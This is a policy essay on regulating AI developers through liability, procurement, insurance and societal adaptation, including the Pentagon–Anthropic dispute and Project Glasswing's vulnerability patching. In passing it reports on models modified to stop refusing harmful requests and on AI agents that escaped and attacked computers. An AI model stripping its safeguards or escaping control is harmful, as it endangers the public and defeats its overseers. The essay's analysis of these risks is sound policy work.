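Higher fines wouldn't change most of the entries in this table. The maker of an uncensored model can be anonymous, so officials may have nobody to send a demand to. A law may cover a foreign company that has no staff, customers or property for a court to reach. Z.ai is outside SB 53's main duties because its revenue is too low. Its stock-market prospectus reported about $43 million for 2024, which would have needed to grow more than tenfold the following year for Z.ai to count as a large frontier developer.

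Models that are already public are the hardest to regulate. The EU gave companies until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with its rules. A company can correct an open-weight model's documents and publish a safer version, but neither these steps nor a recall order would change the copies on other people's machines.

### Making developers pay for harm

A legal system can make developers pay for harm afterwards instead of telling them what to do beforehand. Liability needs no compute threshold, and in principle it applies to a person with one graphics card as much as to OpenAI. California's SB 53 imposes no liability on developers for downstream harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Ordinary law on negligence and defective products still applies,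 and Florida is testing it in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Two of the ten counts are for negligence and two are for product liability (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*).

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a hobbyist modifies the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and a criminal uses the modified model to shut down a hospital. To win a negligence case against the company, the hospital would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the attack. The company would reply that the hobbyist and the criminal made their own decisions after the release, and that its licence prohibited what they did.

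The hospital's best answer is that the company could have predicted both decisions, given how quickly Abliteration began selling an uncensored GLM-5.3. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should stay responsible for misuse of their systems, just as a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that other people cause if its own security was inadequate. The comparison fits stolen weights well but is less exact for weights that a company published on purpose, because publication also brings large benefits to people who do no harm.

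A court would also have to decide what reasonable care required. If it required not publishing a model with such abilities at all, liability would work much like a ban on open weights. If it required filtering the training data or waiting for defenders to repair their software, the court could compare the company's conduct with that of other developers.

The law gives published safety methods a second way to reach careless developers. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats didn't carry one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Once one developer has published a cheap safeguard that works, other companies will find it harder to defend leaving it out, even if they never promised to use it or don't think it matters.

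Liability can also shift from a company to someone who modifies its model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any business, so a company selling an uncensored model could be liable, while a hobbyist giving away the same files probably wouldn't be.

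Even a liable hobbyist may have no reason to be careful if they are what economists call judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay for the damage they cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a modified model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and that a $1,000 precaution would eliminate that risk. The expected damage is $1 million, so the precaution is well worth taking. But a hobbyist with savings of $20,000 can't lose more than that, so their expected loss is only $20, and they would rather take the chance than spend $1,000.

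Large companies are also judgment-proof when the damage exceeds what they are worth. A company worth $10 billion would take the same precaution, because it could lose the full $1 billion. If the possible damage were $1 trillion, it would still lose at most $10 billion, so it would treat the danger as a hundredth of its true size. American law caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available to the industry, which leaves a similar shortfall. This arrangement ensures that victims are paid quickly but, as Kierans and colleagues point out, doesn't limit the harm. Liability also fails if a catastrophe is so bad that no courts are left to hear a lawsuit.

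As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when a developer causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should be able to add punitive damages for the risk it took. Courts could then make a company pay before a catastrophe bankrupts it or kills the people it would owe. This would suit cases such as the summer's escaped agents, but it wouldn't deter a criminal whose plan depends on not getting caught.

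### DNA orders and dangerous ships

Other industries have had to apply safety rules to a careless minority. Scientists can order custom DNA online, and a supplier that doesn't check its orders might send someone parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009, several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who the customer is. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

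Such wide coverage is impressive for a voluntary scheme and makes careless or accidental orders less likely to succeed, but it does less to stop someone who is trying to evade it. Suppose members hold 80% of capacity and catch 90% of malicious orders, while other suppliers catch none. A malicious buyer who picks a supplier at random, in proportion to capacity, will succeed 28% of the time. One who checks the membership list and avoids members will always succeed. In reality some non-members screen their orders too, but the buyer needs only one that doesn't.

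The members' screening has also been weaker than the promise suggests. In an experiment reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of them, including consortium members, shipped the fragments. Getting the remaining 20% of the industry to join would therefore not have been enough. The United States tried to add pressure in 2024 by telling scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

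Ship inspection has a better record. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country that enforces few rules, much as an AI company might move somewhere permissive. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have countered this through an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. Inspectors check foreign ships when they enter port, focusing on those with bad records or from poorly performing registries, and can detain a ship until its owner repairs it. If a ship keeps failing, the authorities can ban it from every port in the region, at first for three months and eventually for good.

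About 9.5% of inspections under the agreement led to a detention in 2000, compared with about 3.8% in 2023. Other changes in shipping may explain part of the fall. But in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008), Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found from Swedish records that inspectors reported 63% fewer defects at a ship's next inspection. Owners seem to have repaired their ships because a delay in port is expensive.

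A cargo ship has to enter a port to earn money, so the inspectors could find its defects there without persuading the country that registered it or tracking down every careless owner. The system fails when ships can avoid strict ports altogether. Tankers carrying sanctioned oil can do this, and some of the oldest and worst-maintained ships are in that trade.

Governments could check AI developers that sell something in a similar way. Abliteration needs customers, a server and a way to take payments, so a government could require it to monitor its service for attacks, as a port can require a ship to have working lifeboats. None of the laws in the table clearly requires this. A rule for anyone who sells access to a highly capable model, whoever trained it, would cover such companies but not hobbyists who experiment at home.

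Once someone has published a model's weights, there is no later point at which to check everyone who gets them. Someone who wants GLM-5.3, for example, can copy it from a friend. DNA suppliers, by contrast, can refuse each new order, because customers need new molecules every time. The closest equivalent for AI is therefore a check before a company publishes the weights of a very capable model. Perhaps a dozen companies in the world have such a model to inspect.

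### Small companies, large companies and foreign ones

Extending the laws to more developers would have drawbacks. If tests and paperwork cost $500,000 a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but half the revenue of one earning $1 million. Small teams already struggle to tell which safety policies apply to them. Legislators have mostly responded by exempting small companies, which spares them this burden but leaves out some of the developers that voluntary practice also fails to reach.

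It would be better to base the duty on what the developer does. Someone who fine-tunes a small model to sort invoices needs no new rules, but someone who publishes the weights of a model that can carry out a network attack does, even if they have only ten employees. The government could pay for the necessary tests. Regulators would have to know what a model can do before deciding whether a rule applies, which is harder than looking up a company's revenue. They could start with the cheap capability tests that government institutes already run.

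Critics also worry that rules will protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That might be suspicious, since a company gains if the law demands only what it already does. But the present laws burden OpenAI and exempt its smaller rivals, so they are poorly suited to keeping those rivals out. The objection would be much stronger against a licence that every developer needed. Howard's fear that a few companies will hold all the power applies there too.

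Lawmakers also disagree about where in the supply chain the burden should fall. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a rule that binds only the company adapting an AI system can lead the company that built it to do less safety work. The European and American laws bind the company that built the system, which avoids that problem but leaves nobody responsible for safeguards that a modifier removes.

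The remaining objection is that developers will move to countries with weaker laws. The EU and New York have tried to prevent this by covering models used in their territory, whoever made them. The Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the European market. Large companies are reluctant to give up European customers, so the threat of enforcement works on those that earn money there. A company that gives its weights away and has no European business could ignore a fine, and blocking its official page would mostly affect people who don't know where else to get the weights.

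American companies could face weaker rules without relocating. In June, members of both parties circulated a draft federal law that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for requiring companies near the frontier to publish what they do, but publicity does less to restrain a developer that is proud of having no safeguards.

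### What the United States and China agreed

Rules shared by the United States and China would cover nearly all the companies able to train a frontier model, and neither country's companies could complain that the other's were exempt. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel is useful when an AI system escapes and attacks computers in another country, because that country's government needs to know quickly that it isn't facing a deliberate attack.

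Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

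The two governments have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other, but they have not announced a common threshold, shared tests, a rule about publishing weights, or who would check that companies comply. The EU is pursuing a wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk reports that the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections will make one easier to reach. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

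A treaty could limit what hobbyists and criminals can do without binding them directly, because they depend on a small number of companies, many of them Chinese, for capable open-weight models. If the United States and China agreed that no company may publish the weights of models above some level of hacking or biological ability until outside testers have examined them, everyone who adapts those models would have to wait too. China would be giving up more, because its companies compete by openly releasing the kind of models that American companies sell. It might want easier access to American chips in return, which would help those companies train their next models sooner.

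## Pressure from buyers and insurers

A customer can refuse to buy from a careless developer without waiting for a law or a treaty. Insurers can put pressure on the companies that use the developer's models. Both act through contracts, so they can influence developers too small to meet the legal thresholds, as long as those developers sell something.

A hospital that wants a program to summarise patients' notes can make evidence of safety, such as test results, a condition of the contract. If the software company selling the program didn't train the model inside it, the company asks the model's developer for the evidence. The developer must then supply it or risk losing the software company's business.

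When the software company applies for insurance against lawsuits, the insurer asks how it tests its product, then sets a price, excludes some kinds of loss, or sends an inspector. The company changes its practice if that is cheaper than paying more or going uninsured. It may have little choice, because many customers buy only from insured suppliers.

### What government buyers ask for

The US government is one of the world's largest buyers of software. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells federal agencies what to demand when they buy a language model. The seller must provide a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, including the results of tests for political bias. The contract must let the agency cancel if the seller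 refuses to correct a violation.

The memorandum's two aims are that models answer truthfully and stay politically neutral. Agencies may learn about a model's dangerous abilities from the model summary, but nothing requires the model to be safe in that respect. National security systems and models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence are exempt, although agencies should still examine the open-source models before use.

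The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, added its own clause on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may test a model automatically for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. A contractor must also give notice within seven days of any material change that weakens the model's safeguards. This notice requirement is the part of the clause most relevant to catastrophic risk, but it applies only to safeguards the model already has.

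The clause is meant to pass these demands up the supply chain. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), contractors must include the clause's terms in contracts with subcontractors who develop or run a model that handles government data. They must also collect statements of compliance and keep records of their checks.

A small contractor may not have the bargaining power to do this. Baker Botts, another law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under an early draft, the company would have had to certify that its model's developer complied with every provision, even though the company had bought access under click-through terms it couldn't negotiate. The final version asks contractors to use "best efforts" to check subcontractors, which is more realistic but gives the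 developer less reason to respond.

### Company questionnaires and certificates

Private buyers usually send suppliers a security questionnaire or ask for a certificate from an outside auditor. The most common request in the United States is for a SOC 2 report, which covers how a company protects its customers' data. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI risks. It certifies the organisation's procedures, so a developer could follow them diligently and still release a dangerous model.

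AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, goes further by including safeguards against cyberattacks and against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, alongside privacy and reliability. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines audits with insurance, introduced it in 2025.

| Requirement | Main concern | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Federal memorandum | Truthfulness and political neutrality | Only what the model summary happens to include |
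| GSA clause | Government data, accuracy and bias | Optional safety tests and notice of weaker safeguards |
| SOC 2 | Security and privacy of customers' data | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedures for managing AI risks | Depends on the risks the organisation identifies |
| AIUC-1 | Security and reliability of AI agents | Includes safeguards against severe misuse |

Most buyers ask about harm they would suffer themselves. A hospital that leaks patients' records faces lawsuits and angry patients, so it asks about privacy. It would suffer from an engineered pandemic too, but so would everyone else, and one hospital's questionnaire would do little to prevent it. Evidence about catastrophic risks is therefore a public good, and each buyer has a reason to let others ask for it.

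### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A powerful buyer can also demand fewer restrictions. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it told the company to remove all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

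Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. Both limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military was using the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

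On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic later told a court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

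The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a designation under a different law. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

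Other parts of the government still wanted Claude. In October GSA negotiated a 40% discount for federal agencies (Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). GSA had considered a rule like the Pentagon's. Its March draft would have given the government the right to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. GSA dropped both provisions in June after industry objected, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

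The two disputed limits concerned what a government may do with AI, and neither would have stopped a criminal or an escaped AI system. But the same pressure could discourage other safeguards. A developer watching the dispute would have learned that keeping a restriction can endanger its business with a network of defence contractors and benefit rivals that have none.

### How safety pays along the supply chain

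Ordinary commercial buyers have a more direct reason to want safe models, because accidents hurt their profits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then decide whether to do further safety work themselves before competing for customers.

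The supplier's safety work benefits every firm, while a firm's own work benefits only itself. If the supplier uses n units of safety data and a firm adds k, the firm's total safety level is k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general safety data is less useful for a particular job than the firm's own. The firm chooses k to minimise

Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β + λk.

The first term is profit lost to accidents, and the second is spending on safety. A measures how sensitive profit is to costs, b how expensive accidents are, β how quickly more data prevents them, and λ the price of a unit of data. The firm keeps adding data until its total reaches

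(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

and adds nothing if the supplier has already gone that far.

Tsoy's main result is that competition generally makes firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales, but they add nothing to the industry's combined profit because its rivals lose them. With five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each firm aims for a safety level 53% above the one that would maximise combined profit. With two firms, the excess is 15%. But more competition doesn't always raise the safety level itself, because it also leaves each firm with less profit to protect.

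The supplier may spend too little because it pays for all of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit through fees. When the firms also do safety work, a supplier that captures half the benefit uses a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry, if ρ is 0.5. The firms make up the difference, so the products are just as safe but the work is more expensive. If the firms rely entirely on the supplier, its underspending can make the products less safe.

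A legal minimum never reduces total safety in Tsoy's model, but a weak one could in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues treat safety spending more simply and leave out competition and bargaining.

Tsoy's model explains why a travel agency's supplier might train a chatbot to avoid bad legal advice. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and the reasoning wouldn't easily apply to them. Each firm in Tsoy's model pays for its own accidents, but a travel agency would pay for almost none of the damage if a criminal used the same language model to attack a power grid. A firm that builds on a free, open-weight language model generally reaches a lower level of safety, because no supplier is earning fees by making it safer for all its customers.

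### Insurers exclude AI

For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI accidents because the policies didn't exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, part of the analytics company Verisk, published standard wording that insurers can use to remove this cover. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers had moved from discussing exclusions to adopting them.

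The broadest of the new general liability exclusions removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A narrower one, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only cover for defamation and similar harms. The exclusions are optional, so an insurer can decide which clients' policies include them.

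The exclusions define generative AI so broadly that they cover almost any system that learns from data and creates content, whether it is a carefully tested model or an uncensored one. A company whose policy has such an exclusion therefore gains nothing from its insurer by choosing the safer model, although it has a stronger reason to avoid accidents it would have to pay for itself. The company may also lose customers because of the exclusion. Gallagher, an insurance broker, warns in *What construction companies should know* that the gap in cover can affect whether a builder meets the terms of its contracts or qualifies to bid.

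Specialist policies reward care better because the insurer examines the AI system before covering it. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering one through the insurance market Lloyd's of London. It pays when a system performs much worse than it did at the initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to the AIUC-1 standard, so a developer must pass tests before getting a policy.

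These insurance products mostly cover errors, leaks and bad advice. They give a developer a reason to make its product reliable, and the tests may also uncover more serious problems. But an insurer will pay for expensive tests only if they help reduce the claims it has to pay.

### Losses too large to insure

Insurance works best when losses are independent. An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million to an AI accident, would expect to pay about $100 million a year. If the accidents were independent, it would almost never pay more than $130 million, so it could set its prices with some confidence.

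Now suppose that all 10,000 clients use the same model, and a single flaw would harm either all of them or none. The insurer would still pay $100 million a year on average, but each year it would have a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that led to thousands of losses at once.

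Insurers protect themselves by capping how much a policy will pay, which also removes their financial reason to care about damage above the cap. If a policy pays at most $50 million, a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster adds $50,000 to the expected claims, whether the disaster would cause $1 billion or $1 trillion in damage. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to charge more to a developer that could cause the larger disaster, or to spend more on inspecting it.

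Governments could require developers to carry more insurance, and could themselves promise to pay losses above some level, as the United States does for terrorism. That promise would make insurance available, but the government would then have to set prices or safety conditions for the part it covers. Otherwise developers could take larger risks at taxpayers' expense.

### Whether cyber insurers improved security

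Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, has existed since the 1990s and gives some idea of what to expect. Insurers hoped to learn which precautions worked and charge careless clients more. For a long time, they managed this only to a limited extent.

Sasha Romanosky and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 by reading policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators and comparing the questions insurers asked with the formulas they used to set prices. Many formulas used only a flat rate or the client's size and industry, while more sophisticated ones also counted the client's security measures. Under the simpler formulas, a client that improved its security wouldn't have paid any less.

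In 2021 Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, studied cyber insurance through interviews and workshops and concluded that it had so far done little to improve security. Insurers competing for clients had little reason to be demanding, since clients could go to a less strict insurer. AI insurers will have the same incentive to be lenient.

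Expensive ransomware attacks then made insurers stricter. By the end of 2021, Marsh, a large insurance broker, reported that cyber insurance prices for its American clients had risen 130% in a year. In a 2024 survey of 5,000 computing and security managers in 14 countries, the security company Sophos found that 97% of those with cyber insurance had improved their defences partly to help their insurance position. About three-quarters said the improvements had let them get cover. Sophos sells such defences, and managers may overstate what they have done, but the figures suggest that insurers' demands had begun to influence companies' defences.

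Data on actual attacks is better evidence. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, matched clients' answers about their security with their later claims. Clients that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that didn't. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, which many insurers insist on, helped much less unless the client did it everywhere. The comparison can't separate the effect of one precaution from that of being a generally careful company, and it doesn't show that insurance caused anyone to take the precaution.

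None of these studies assigned insurance at random, so the size of its effect is unknown. Most plausibly, insurers can spread cheap, proven precautions once a wave of claims has frightened them. Even then, they may learn slowly. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of people who handle security breaches and found that lawyers often discouraged written reports on what went wrong, because an opponent might use them in court. AI insurers will have many chatbot errors to learn from, but they can't wait for a series of catastrophes to learn which precautions work.

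### Which developers need careful customers

Small software teams may feel this pressure most, because a contract that depends on a safety check gives them a reason to spend scarce staff time and money on one. They can also learn which checks to do from a certificate's requirements.

Buyers can sway a well-funded company in a hurry only if enough of them insist on safety testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $400 million in profit from its customers and that proper testing costs $60 million. The developer gains from testing if customers who bring in more than 15% of that profit would otherwise leave. If the tests also delay a release and lose it another $100 million, that share has to exceed 40%. Even then, a company with patient investors might skip the tests and accept the loss of customers, in the hope of winning a much larger market later.

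The largest buyers haven't used this power consistently. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, within a week of xAI's chatbot praising Hitler on X and the company releasing Grok 4 without a system card. In September GSA arranged for federal agencies to use Grok for 42 cents each. In 2026 the government tried to cut off Anthropic for keeping two restrictions. Withdrawing revenue from careless companies could still work, but in these cases the federal government did the opposite.

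Buyers have less influence over developers that release their models for free. A hospital that downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on its own machines pays Z.ai nothing, so Z.ai loses no revenue if the hospital stops. The hospital also has no contract through which to demand test results. Customers who pay to use the model on Z.ai's servers have more influence, and could ask the company to hold back the weights of its next model for longer. Z.ai might well refuse, because it attracts many of those customers by releasing weights for free.

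Sellers of uncensored models serve customers who want fewer safeguards. Abliteration would lose its main selling point if it met the safety requirements of a cautious buyer such as a hospital. Hobbyists have no customers and rarely buy business insurance. Criminals don't need an insurer's approval, and ordinary liability policies don't cover deliberate attacks. Insurers have far more influence over the businesses criminals might attack, because they can require those businesses to fix vulnerable software as a condition of cover.

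## Protecting society from developers no measure reaches

A hospital that fixes flaws in its software is safer from every attacker, including one using a model that no law, hosting site or customer can influence. Some researchers think this kind of protection deserves more effort than controlling who has dangerous models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call it societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They argue that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation can mean avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or recovering from it. For example, police can deter attacks on a power grid, the power company can keep intruders out of its control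 systems, and engineers can practise restarting the grid by hand.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

### Adaptation buffers

The alternative is to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

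In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Ordinary soil contains a little uranium, so eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion. AI is similar because once one developer has reached a particular ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. A policy of permanently denying others that ability would therefore become more invasive and less effective every year.

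Toner accepts that some people will attempt AI-assisted attacks and that a single attack could kill millions. She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| A frontier model gains the ability | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and kept its weights private |
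| Defenders use it first | About 50 organisations began searching their software for flaws |
| Owners repair the weaknesses | Repairs began in the spring and were still going on in November |
| An open-weight model catches up | Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, about 20 weeks after the announcement |

Somebody has to find each flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch and install it on every affected machine before the open-weight model arrives. The number of flaws matters as much as the time each one takes. A programmer who needs two weeks per flaw and works on one at a time can repair ten in 20 weeks. If there are a hundred to repair, attackers will still be able to exploit the other 90.

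The plan also requires the frontier developer to notice the ability before releasing the model and to keep the weights from being stolen. If a second developer publishes an equally capable model a month later, the buffer lasts a month, however careful the first developer was.

### What Project Glasswing repaired

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is the best-documented test of this idea. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the partners. They were sensible choices because one repair to their software can protect many users. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reports that the programme later grew to roughly 200 organisations.

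Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found by the partners between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The evidence on repairs is patchier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Companies using a publicly available Claude model to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were quick largely because they could change the code themselves. Outsiders cannot see most of the partners' repairs, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing who found the flaw.

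More is known about open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) give later figures for flaws of every severity.

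| | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | About 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, by Anthropic's broader count | 421 | 629 |
| Flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 202 | 217 |

The September figures matter most because the buffer had ended only days earlier, when GLM-5.3's weights came out. By then, open-source maintainers had patched about one in six of the flaws they had been told about, and fewer than one in 60 of the possible flaws Anthropic had found.

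VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the ledger and finds only 15 new fixes in two months. Anthropic's broader count, which includes any flaw patched since it was reported, even if the maintainer never replied, rose by 208 over the same period. The broader count is the better guide to safety, because a patch protects users whether or not anyone updates the ledger. Neither company is neutral on the number of repairs, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

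The raw totals also exaggerate the danger. Roughly half of the reports in the November figure were less than two months old. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities.

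Human attention was the main bottleneck. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, well within a 20-week buffer. But Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months. At that rate, the rest would take almost two more years. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Kapoor and his co-authors' point about the pace of organisations therefore applies to defenders as well as attackers.

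In October Anthropic began offering projects reports that no person had checked, which clears its own queue but gives volunteers more work. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller scheme, checks every flaw and attaches evidence before contacting a maintainer. It says that 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported are now fixed. The comparison isn't exact, since KIberblick chose only 15 projects, but it suggests that money for checking and patching would help more than another tool for finding flaws. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers, but credits don't directly pay for anyone's time.

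Delay is also becoming more dangerous. From January 2027, Anthropic will generally give maintainers 30 days to deal with a serious flaw before publishing the details, down from 90 now. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for months. It also acknowledges that some flaws, including those in critical infrastructure, can't be fixed that quickly.

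This overlap helps defenders who finish patching. If a defender's model and an attacker's model tend to find the same flaws, each repair removes a flaw that the attacker would probably have found. Patching a tenth of all flaws could then prevent much more than a tenth of the attacks, if defenders start with the flaws that are easiest to find.

VulnCheck argues that the danger has been overstated, because attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 flaws it has traced to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring, but flaws often enter public catalogues only when a patch is available, so the low figure could equally mean that the patches came in time.

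Companies keep adding software with new flaws. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that researchers found dozens of flaws in programs that connect AI assistants to other computer systems. Five had fixes by late November, but many others didn't.

### Biological threats

This approach suits software because a finished patch can reach millions of machines within days. Defences against disease take longer to build, and the time for building them may already be running out. Toner judged in 2025 that this buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers had seen clear warning signs in their own tests.

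The Covid-19 vaccines show how long one of these defences takes. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was the fastest vaccine ever developed for a new disease, yet eleven months is longer than most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber skills. The vaccine makers couldn't start until they had the virus, so an early warning about AI would have let them finish sooner only if somebody had used it to build factories or test vaccine designs in advance.

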